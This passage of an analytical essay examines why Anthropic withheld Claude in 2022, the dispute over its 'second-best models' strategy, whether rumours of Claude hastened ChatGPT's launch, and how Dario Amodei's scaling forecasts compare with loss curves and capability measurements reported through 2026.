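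They also looked for a regular pattern like the one Kaplan and McCandlish, who both worked on the paper, had found in loss. As training went on, the assistant's reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities for the same text differ. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the divergence. Anthropic was now measuring how an assistant's behaviour changed with training, though over a much narrower range than the scaling laws had covered.

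In the December paper, Anthropic's team started with assistants trained only to be helpful, then tried to make them harmless using feedback from an AI model instead of human judgements. For comparison, they also trained assistants on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and noted from the April work that this made an assistant significantly more harmless than training for helpfulness alone. So Anthropic already knew one way to make an assistant refuse bad requests, but it was still developing the method that Amodei later described to the CFR audience as training Claude on a set of principles.

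Outsiders also used Claude before its release. According to Singh, by March 2023 a few partners had been testing it for months, including the search engine DuckDuckGo, the question-and-answer site Quora, and Notion, which makes software for organising work. That puts the start of testing in the autumn or winter, though it is unclear if this was before or after ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic could therefore have let the public talk to Claude in the summer of 2022. By then, paid workers had spent months attacking it, but few, if any, ordinary customers had used it.

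### Other reasons to wait

An obvious possibility is that Anthropic lacked the means to launch a product, though Amodei does not say so in any of his accounts. The company had about 50 people that summer and had been set up to do research first and find a product later. A public chatbot needs people to handle complaints, abuse and outages, so Anthropic's researchers and engineers would have had to stop other work.

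Anthropic could have afforded the chips for a modest launch, having raised $580 million in spring 2022 for large-scale experiments. It has not published the size of the first Claude, but the largest model that Askell and colleagues described in December 2021 had 52 billion parameters. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or roughly 10¹¹ for a model of that size. If a million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, or about 750 words, the model would need 10²⁰ operations a day. A dozen chips could do that if each ran constantly at 10¹⁴ operations a second. A hundred or several hundred is more realistic, because chips serving a chatbot are sometimes idle and also have to process users' questions. A hundred million users would have needed a hundred times as many chips, which would have strained the company badly.

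A shortage of staff or chips could explain why Anthropic did not attempt a launch on ChatGPT's scale, but not why it offered no waiting list, paid access for programmers or demonstration. It also doesn't explain the remark in Core Views about the gap between Claude and the public state of the art, which Anthropic is unlikely to have mentioned if its real problem had been a lack of engineers. These shortages may have made waiting easier to accept, and a founder telling the story afterwards would have little reason to mention them.

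Safety testing is a better-supported explanation, because the 2022 papers show the company working on it. But Amodei weakened this explanation at the CFR event when he said that developers and governments can test models in advance, but that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". If so, half a year of private testing could find the obvious faults, but the rest would appear only after launch. The delay makes more sense as a way to work on safety methods, or to avoid provoking competitors, than as a way to establish that Claude was safe.

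Amodei's doubts at the time also make the sacrifice look smaller than it does in later tellings. In an interview that a blogger posted as *Prompt to Claude for summarizing trancated transcript of Ezra Klien interview*, he told Ezra Klein that the public had paid surprisingly little attention to language models in 2021 and 2022, although they kept getting better. He wondered whether he had been "right about the technology, but wrong about the economic impact". When ChatGPT came out, all the growth he had expected arrived at once.

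Someone with that doubt in the summer of 2022 thought he was postponing a product that people might have ignored like everything before it, not giving up the consumer market. Amodei told Kamath that the decision turned out to be very expensive, but he learned that later, and hindsight bias can make such a choice look braver than it was.

The doubt is also hard to reconcile with the fear of an arms race, since a product that nobody notices doesn't start one. The two are compatible if Amodei was thinking about other developers, not the public. He hinted at this when he told Kamath that Anthropic and "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were. A few competitors might have reacted to a strong public Claude even if ordinary people had ignored it. After ChatGPT, by contrast, the public's enthusiasm forced competitors to move.

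### A policy of second-best models

The best evidence that Amodei was thinking about racing before ChatGPT comes from outside the company. In March 2024 Branwen, the essayist who had championed the scaling hypothesis in 2020, disclosed on an online forum a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. In Branwen's account, Anthropic planned to invest heavily in scaling and build models at the frontier or beyond it for safety research. It would release only "second-best models" and wait for another company to raise the public standard before catching up, so that it would neither feed a race nor become irrelevant.

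Branwen's account is also a recollection, written about seventeen months after the conversation as part of an argument about Anthropic's conduct. Other evidence supports it. In their joint interview of March 2022, Amodei had already argued against racing ahead, and his sister had used a withheld model as her example of what the company's legal form protects. A year before the Claude 3 dispute, a reader discussing Core Views on the forum reported a similar conversation with an employee, who said Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the pack without leading it.

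There is a small mismatch with the March 2023 release. Anthropic wrote that the gap to the public state of the art was smaller, which suggests that Claude was still slightly ahead. This puzzled the same reader, who guessed that Claude led the products people could use but not the models other companies had not released. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, which would make the guess correct.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as an advance on competing models, people disputed whether any of this had amounted to a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had come away from a conversation with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. A critical essay on the company later reported that a former FTX executive, another early investor, had the same impression. Critics said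 Anthropic had attracted money and staff from people who cared about safety by letting them believe this. Some accepted that Anthropic had made no explicit commitment, but thought it must have known about the belief and never corrected it.

The critics also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". One critic asked how a company could tell investors it hoped for an unbeatable lead while telling others it would avoid a meaningful lead.

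Anthropic's defenders disputed that the company had promised to stay behind the frontier and that Claude 3 had broken such a promise. One Anthropic researcher said the strategy, as outsiders could learn it before 2023, had always been looser, and was to think carefully about when to release and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. Another participant said some employees had described staying behind the frontier as a de facto priority in earlier years, but never a policy. Others argued that Claude 3 had hardly moved the frontier. Apart from one test of graduate-level science questions, it did little better than the year-old GPT-4, and it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4.

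Branwen saw no direct contradiction between the pitch and the policy, because a company can build a model far better than its competitors', keep it in reserve and sell the second-best. Newcomers then stay away, because the leader could release the better model the moment they became a threat. Branwen compared this to the long coexistence of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. A critic found it hard to believe that investors would invest billions on the understanding that the company would never sell a substantially better product than its main competitor. Branwen answered that investors had accepted stranger terms, including those of a company that told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

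There is better evidence that Anthropic intended to stay behind its competitors than that it committed to doing so. Several people outside the company heard much the same strategy, one of them before ChatGPT's release. But nobody has produced a text in which Anthropic promised to stay behind, and its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 makes further scaling depend on safety measures, without reference to competitors' progress. The intention seems to have lapsed between those conversations and the policy, without an announcement. Critics can fairly complain about that silence, whatever the exact wording of the conversations. Still, the dispute supports Amodei's account of 2022, because the people who accuse him of breaking his word agree that he was talking about restraint before the race began.

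### Did rumours of Claude bring ChatGPT forward?

Holding Claude back could delay a race only if competitors did not know about it. There are signs that OpenAI did.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, which carries a Reuters account of the rivalry, describes two projects at OpenAI in 2022. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November, rumours of Anthropic's project "galvanized Altman". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

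The rumour is older than this account. In the forum discussion of Core Views, one commenter asked whether news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter's best guess, given a probability of only about 30 per cent, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The story was therefore circulating in AI circles while the events were still recent, so it is unlikely to be a later invention, though Reuters's sources may have heard the same gossip.

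People at OpenAI describe a more hesitant launch. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* quotes Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer, telling CNBC that executives had spent a whole meeting on whether to release ChatGPT a few weeks before the launch. "People were not 100% sure" that it was the right thing to do or worth their time, he said. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, citing several anonymous current and former employees, reports that some staff had doubted the project would succeed because a chatbot Meta had released months earlier had flopped. It also reports that ChatGPT's success was an enormous surprise inside the company.

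These accounts are compatible. Rumours in the middle of the month could well have prompted a meeting a few weeks before 30 November, and an executive who expected little from a chatbot might still have wanted to release it before a competitor released one. OpenAI was already building an assistant, so a rumour could have determined the release date without being the reason the product existed. The 30 per cent guess that Claude inspired ChatGPT is therefore a much bolder claim than the one about timing, and the two parallel projects at OpenAI are evidence against it.

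If the March plan was real, it affects Amodei's estimate that the world "gained a few months", because the gain depends on what one compares the outcome with.

| Course of events | When a popular chatbot probably appears |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude in the summer | About August 2022 |
| Anthropic holds Claude back and rumours spread, as happened | 30 November 2022 |
| Anthropic holds Claude back and nobody hears of it | About March 2023 |
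| Anthropic never builds Claude | About March 2023 |

Anthropic's delay gave the world about three more months before the race began than a summer release would have, as Amodei said, but about three fewer than if Anthropic had never built Claude. The dates are rough, and OpenAI might have moved early for some other reason. Still, a developer can put pressure on its competitors by building a frontier model, even without releasing it, which is a difficulty for Anthropic's founding premise that safety researchers need such models. Amodei's account to Kamath, in which Anthropic waited and someone else started the race, leaves out this pressure.

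In the forum discussion, one reader who gave Anthropic credit replied to the rumour by ranking the options from least to most likely to speed up development: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something competitors hear about, generating excitement with demonstrations, and releasing it to customers. On that scale, Anthropic ended up in the middle and OpenAI chose the last option. Another participant objected that an action can be very bad even if worse ones were available.

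### What the decision says about scaling

Of the four claims within "scaling works", the decision not to release Claude supports the one about abilities. In 2022, when most people had never talked to a language model, Anthropic judged that Claude was ahead of anything the public could use. That judgement was sound, since a broadly similar assistant amazed people around the world within months. The company that released it had been less sure of such an assistant's power than Anthropic's staff apparently were.

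The decision to hold Claude back is weaker evidence about how much further the founders expected progress to go. If they feared a race, they must have expected the next few models to be more dangerous than Claude. That fits the claims about human-level AI and timing but doesn't establish a date or probability for either. A company worried only about toxic answers and bad publicity might also have waited, since Meta's chatbot had shown that an early launch could go badly.

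People who think Anthropic's leaders mean what they say often cite the 2022 decision not to release Claude, because actions that involve a sacrifice are usually better evidence than words. But the sacrifice the leaders could foresee at the time was much smaller than the one they now describe, and the decision is evidence only in proportion to what they then expected to give up.

The decision to hold Claude back also doesn't show when Anthropic's leaders came to believe in scaling. By the summer of 2022, the scaling laws had been public for more than two years, and most of the founders had worked on GPT-3. Someone convinced by GPT-3 in 2020 would have had the same reason to hold Claude back as someone convinced at Baidu in 2014.

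## Have the forecasts that followed from the belief come true?

From August 2023, Amodei gave dates, and sometimes sums of money, for what he expected from scaling. Several of those dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A model "could" pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 | Correct |
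| August 2023 | Training models for long tasks will need little extra compute | No date | Probably wrong |
| September 2023 | The costliest models will cost about $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 | 2024 and 2025 | Probably too high for Claude; unclear elsewhere |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | 2026 at the earliest | Not yet |
| March 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months | June to September 2025 | Correct at Anthropic, by Amodei's account |
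| February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, 90 per cent likely | 2036 | Not due |
| February 2026 | The same within one to three years, about 50 per cent likely | 2027 to 2029 | Not due |

### Conversation, money and code

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold, but that a model that seems "basically like a generally well educated human" over an hour or so of conversation could be two or three years away. When they spoke again in February 2026, Patel told him he had been right, though Patel restated the forecast as what people "should expect", which is firmer than "could happen". Amodei had not said who would judge the model or what would count as passing, so Patel's verdict rests on general agreement.

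Patel also said the result left him unsatisfied, because he had assumed such a system would automate much of office work. Amodei, however, had said in 2023 that models might pass the conversation test well before they changed the economy or took over AI research, partly because companies need time to fit a new tool into their work.

Amodei's forecast about costs did worse. In a September 2023 conversation with Midha, he put the cost of the most expensive models at about $100 million, give or take a factor of two, and expected several developers to reach $1 billion the next year. Developers of leading models rarely publish such costs, but Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*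 (2026).

That is about 330 times what GPT-3 used. At Branwen's estimate of $5 million for GPT-3, that much computation would have cost about $1.6 billion in 2020. Computation has since become cheaper, and on AI Impacts' figures the cost falls to between $50 million and $500 million. So most of the 2026 Claude models probably cost less than Amodei expected the largest models to cost in 2024. Other developers may have spent more on their largest runs.

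The same disclosure helps test a forecast in Anthropic's Core Views statement that compute would grow 1,000-fold between 2023 and 2028. At that rate, the largest models should now use about 150 times as much compute as the best models of early 2023. Most of the 2026 Claude models used at most six times as much. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year suggests that the leading models overall have kept pace with the forecast, but Anthropic has stayed near the front without matching that growth.

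In August 2023 Amodei also told Patel that teaching models to carry out longer tasks would depend on RL, and that he didn't expect this to need "a substantial amount of additional compute". By February 2026 he was describing RL as a second phase of training in which results improve with the logarithm of training time. On that pattern, each further step of improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before, which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 forecast.

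At the CFR event on 10 March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Eleven months later he told Patel that the first part had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. The original forecast had no such limit. In 2026 he wrote more cautiously in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces "most of the code at major AI companies".

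He also told Patel that people had misunderstood the forecast, because the share of lines of code written by AI is "a very weak criterion". He described a progression in which AI writes 90 per cent of lines, then all lines, then does 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks (including testing, setting up machines and writing memos), then all of today's tasks, and finally reduces demand for engineers by 90 per cent. Patel made the same point with compilers, which turn human-written code into machine instructions and so already "write" all software in a sense. Amodei's own estimates also show this. He guessed that coding models had sped up work by 5 per cent in mid-2025, about when the 90 per cent forecast came due, and by 15 to 20 per cent in early 2026.

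### Geniuses in a data centre

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. He meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same computer interfaces as a person working remotely. In February 2026, before anyone knew the outcome, he told Patel, "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". He was now describing the earliest date in his essay as the date he had expected, though he called it a hunch and said he could be off by a year or two.

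Amodei said that if the forecast came true, "Everyone in Washington would know it," and by that test it has not. Models now exceed nearly everyone at some of the work he had in mind but fall short at other parts. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that one of its recent models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found models weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

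It is too early to judge the ten-year forecast, and Amodei gave it more than one probability. Early in the conversation he put it at 90 per cent and said that war or turmoil made it hard to go above 95. Later he described his strong view as "99%, 95%". Anthropic's own choices may also affect the shorter forecast. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would be delayed by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He had told Patel in 2023 that a deliberate slowdown for safety was the main thing that could make his forecasts late.

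### Is loss still falling?

All these forecasts assume that scaling keeps working. In November 2026 OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on this. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence of one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is close to Amodei's blob idea, and it comes from a competitor. It also gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which is another name for loss (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

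OpenAI measured its models' next-token prediction loss on a fixed collection of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It is 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 48 per cent for the unreleased model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own curve. 机器之心 reports the curve in detail. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, three successive Sonnet models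 stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, and Anthropic's strongest internal model reached 0.225 in November 2026. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers can't be compared.

The flat stretch in both curves explains why many people thought scaling had ended. Caputo (2025) wrote early that year in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The idea that scaling had ended was a reasonable description of those years, but it failed as a forecast in 2026.

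Some of the sharp turn may come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, that OpenAI admits its test collection is small, and that OpenAI's models changed how they split text into tokens partway through the series. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the shape of the curve. Anthropic's curve, which the company measured separately, also steepens in 2026.

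A harder problem is that both curves plot loss against date instead of compute. Raschka would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis. If compute grew fivefold a year and the 2020 exponent of 0.05 still applied, a loss of 0.9 would fall by about 0.07 a year. OpenAI's loss fell at about a third of that predicted rate until early 2026 and has fallen at about twice the predicted rate since. The exponent comes from older models and web text, so the comparison is rough, but compute alone is unlikely to have caused such an acceleration.

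Anthropic's explanation, which Kaplan gives in 机器之心's account, is that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in ability, so a model's total training compute is a worse guide to what it can do than its loss is. A small experiment suggests that this progress came mainly from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the publicly known recipe and text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3's, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

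Tests of ability also show no slowdown. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, METR first estimated that this doubled every seven months, then about every 3.5 months for recent models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) confirms the faster rate on harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, most of which are in software, where a program can check the answer.

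### What counts as scaling?

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the gains did not come from scaling in the sense that made Amodei's reputation. Loss covers only pretraining, and models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. 机器之心 reports the following figures from Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

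| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. Pretraining still helped, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, but o3 beat them both with a worse loss than GPT-4.5. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among downloadable models with equal loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting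 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list advances outside pretraining among the four weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges in loss as a measure.

Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up at about the time developers began using more RL and more compute per answer, and training models to reason in writing before replying. Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hadn't focused on that kind of work.

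Amodei replies that RL is scaling too, and says the 2017 document already covered it. He told Patel in 2026 that other companies had published results on mathematics contests in which scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. He expects RL to generalise as the training broadens, as pretraining did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Developers started with mathematics contests, then moved on to code and later to many other tasks.

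Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" Amodei considers basically the same as his own document, is among the doubters. Patel put Sutton's objection to Amodei, warning that his paraphrase might not match Sutton's view exactly. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, or purpose-built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. If developers have to build in such skills one at a time, the objection goes, they lack the learning algorithm and are scaling the wrong thing.

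Amodei called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He said pretraining takes trillions of words, far more than a person reads, but people start with brains shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random numbers. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from its context, and a million tokens is as much as a person reads in days or weeks. Patel asked why, in that case, companies still build a training environment for each office program. Amodei replied that they want to train models on a broad range of tasks so that the models will generalise to skills nobody trained.

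This answers the criticism that developers are merely building in skills, if the models do generalise. It doesn't explain why models need so much more data than people do, and Amodei admitted he didn't know the full answer.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts matter because Amodei himself says Sutskever may have been the first to believe in scaling. In an interview with Patel published on 25 November 2025, Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. He thought that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do, and that RL uses a lot of compute for relatively little learning. Sutskever now runs a start-up, Safe Superintelligence, that depends on new research succeeding, so he has as much of a stake in this view as Amodei has in the opposite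 one.

The events of 2026 partly support both men. Loss fell quickly while most of the Claude models stayed under 10²⁶ operations, so better methods and data contributed more than larger runs, as one would expect in an age of research. But the gains came from pretraining and RL, without the new kind of learning that Sutskever thinks is missing. The models may also have done some of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that ability at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the speedup. The evidence is hard to inspect because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

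### What result would count against Amodei?

The seven factors cover most of what developers do, so the hypothesis can fit gains from many sources. Gains from RL count as scaling a better objective, gains from better text count as improved data quality, and gains from a new network design count as removing an obstacle, as Amodei argued about the Transformer.

In 2023, Patel asked Amodei what he would conclude if scaling stopped short of human level, the outcome that should count most against his belief. Amodei said he would be very surprised, but if a much bigger model turned out no better under every network design, he would blame the next-word objective and turn to some kind of RL. So if pretraining had failed, he would have given up on next-word prediction but kept the broader hypothesis. But he named this alternative before RL produced the gains in the table, so he did not invent it to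 explain them.

The hypothesis does rule some things out. Under it, cleverness and special techniques matter little, so a new learning method that matched the leading models with a thousandth of their data and compute would contradict it. Sutton thinks roughly such a system is possible. If RL results stopped improving across many tasks, even after developers had fixed the numerical faults and broadened the training, that would also count against Amodei's claim that RL follows the same trend as pretraining.

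In 2026 Amodei described another possible failure to Patel: models might master tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, but generalise only partly to others, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost certain this wouldn't happen, because he already saw substantial generalisation. METR's results on judgement are an early sign of such a gap, though a single round of tests can't show whether it is closing. If models still couldn't design a useful experiment in 2030, after years of further rapid gains in code and mathematics, that would count against his view of generalisation as well as his timing.

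Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis as Amodei states it. If better methods have mattered more than compute, techniques matter a good deal, unless every useful technique counts as removing an obstacle. Supporters could make the hypothesis testable by saying in advance which kinds of improvement would not count as removing an obstacle.

### What a correct forecast can show

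Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced "about as I expected", give or take a year or two, though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the direction code took. His record since 2023 supports much of this. But a forecast is evidence of what someone believed when they made it, and every forecast in the table dates from after ChatGPT. Someone who first took scaling seriously in December 2022 could have made Amodei's prediction about well-educated conversation eight months later.

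A correct forecast is also weak evidence of how firmly a person held a belief. Suppose Amodei is equally likely to have privately given an event a 90 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. If the event happens, the odds become 0.9 to 0.5 in favour of the higher figure, a probability of only 64 per cent. Four independent successes would raise that to 91 per cent, but these forecasts are not independent. They all follow from the same trend, so a person who guessed the trend correctly would get several of them right.

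The wrong forecasts are equally poor evidence that the belief came late or was weak. In September 2023 Amodei told Midha that more money was the biggest factor in progress, and he seems to have overestimated how much developers would have to spend. Someone who believed in compute early and sincerely would have been especially likely to make that mistake.
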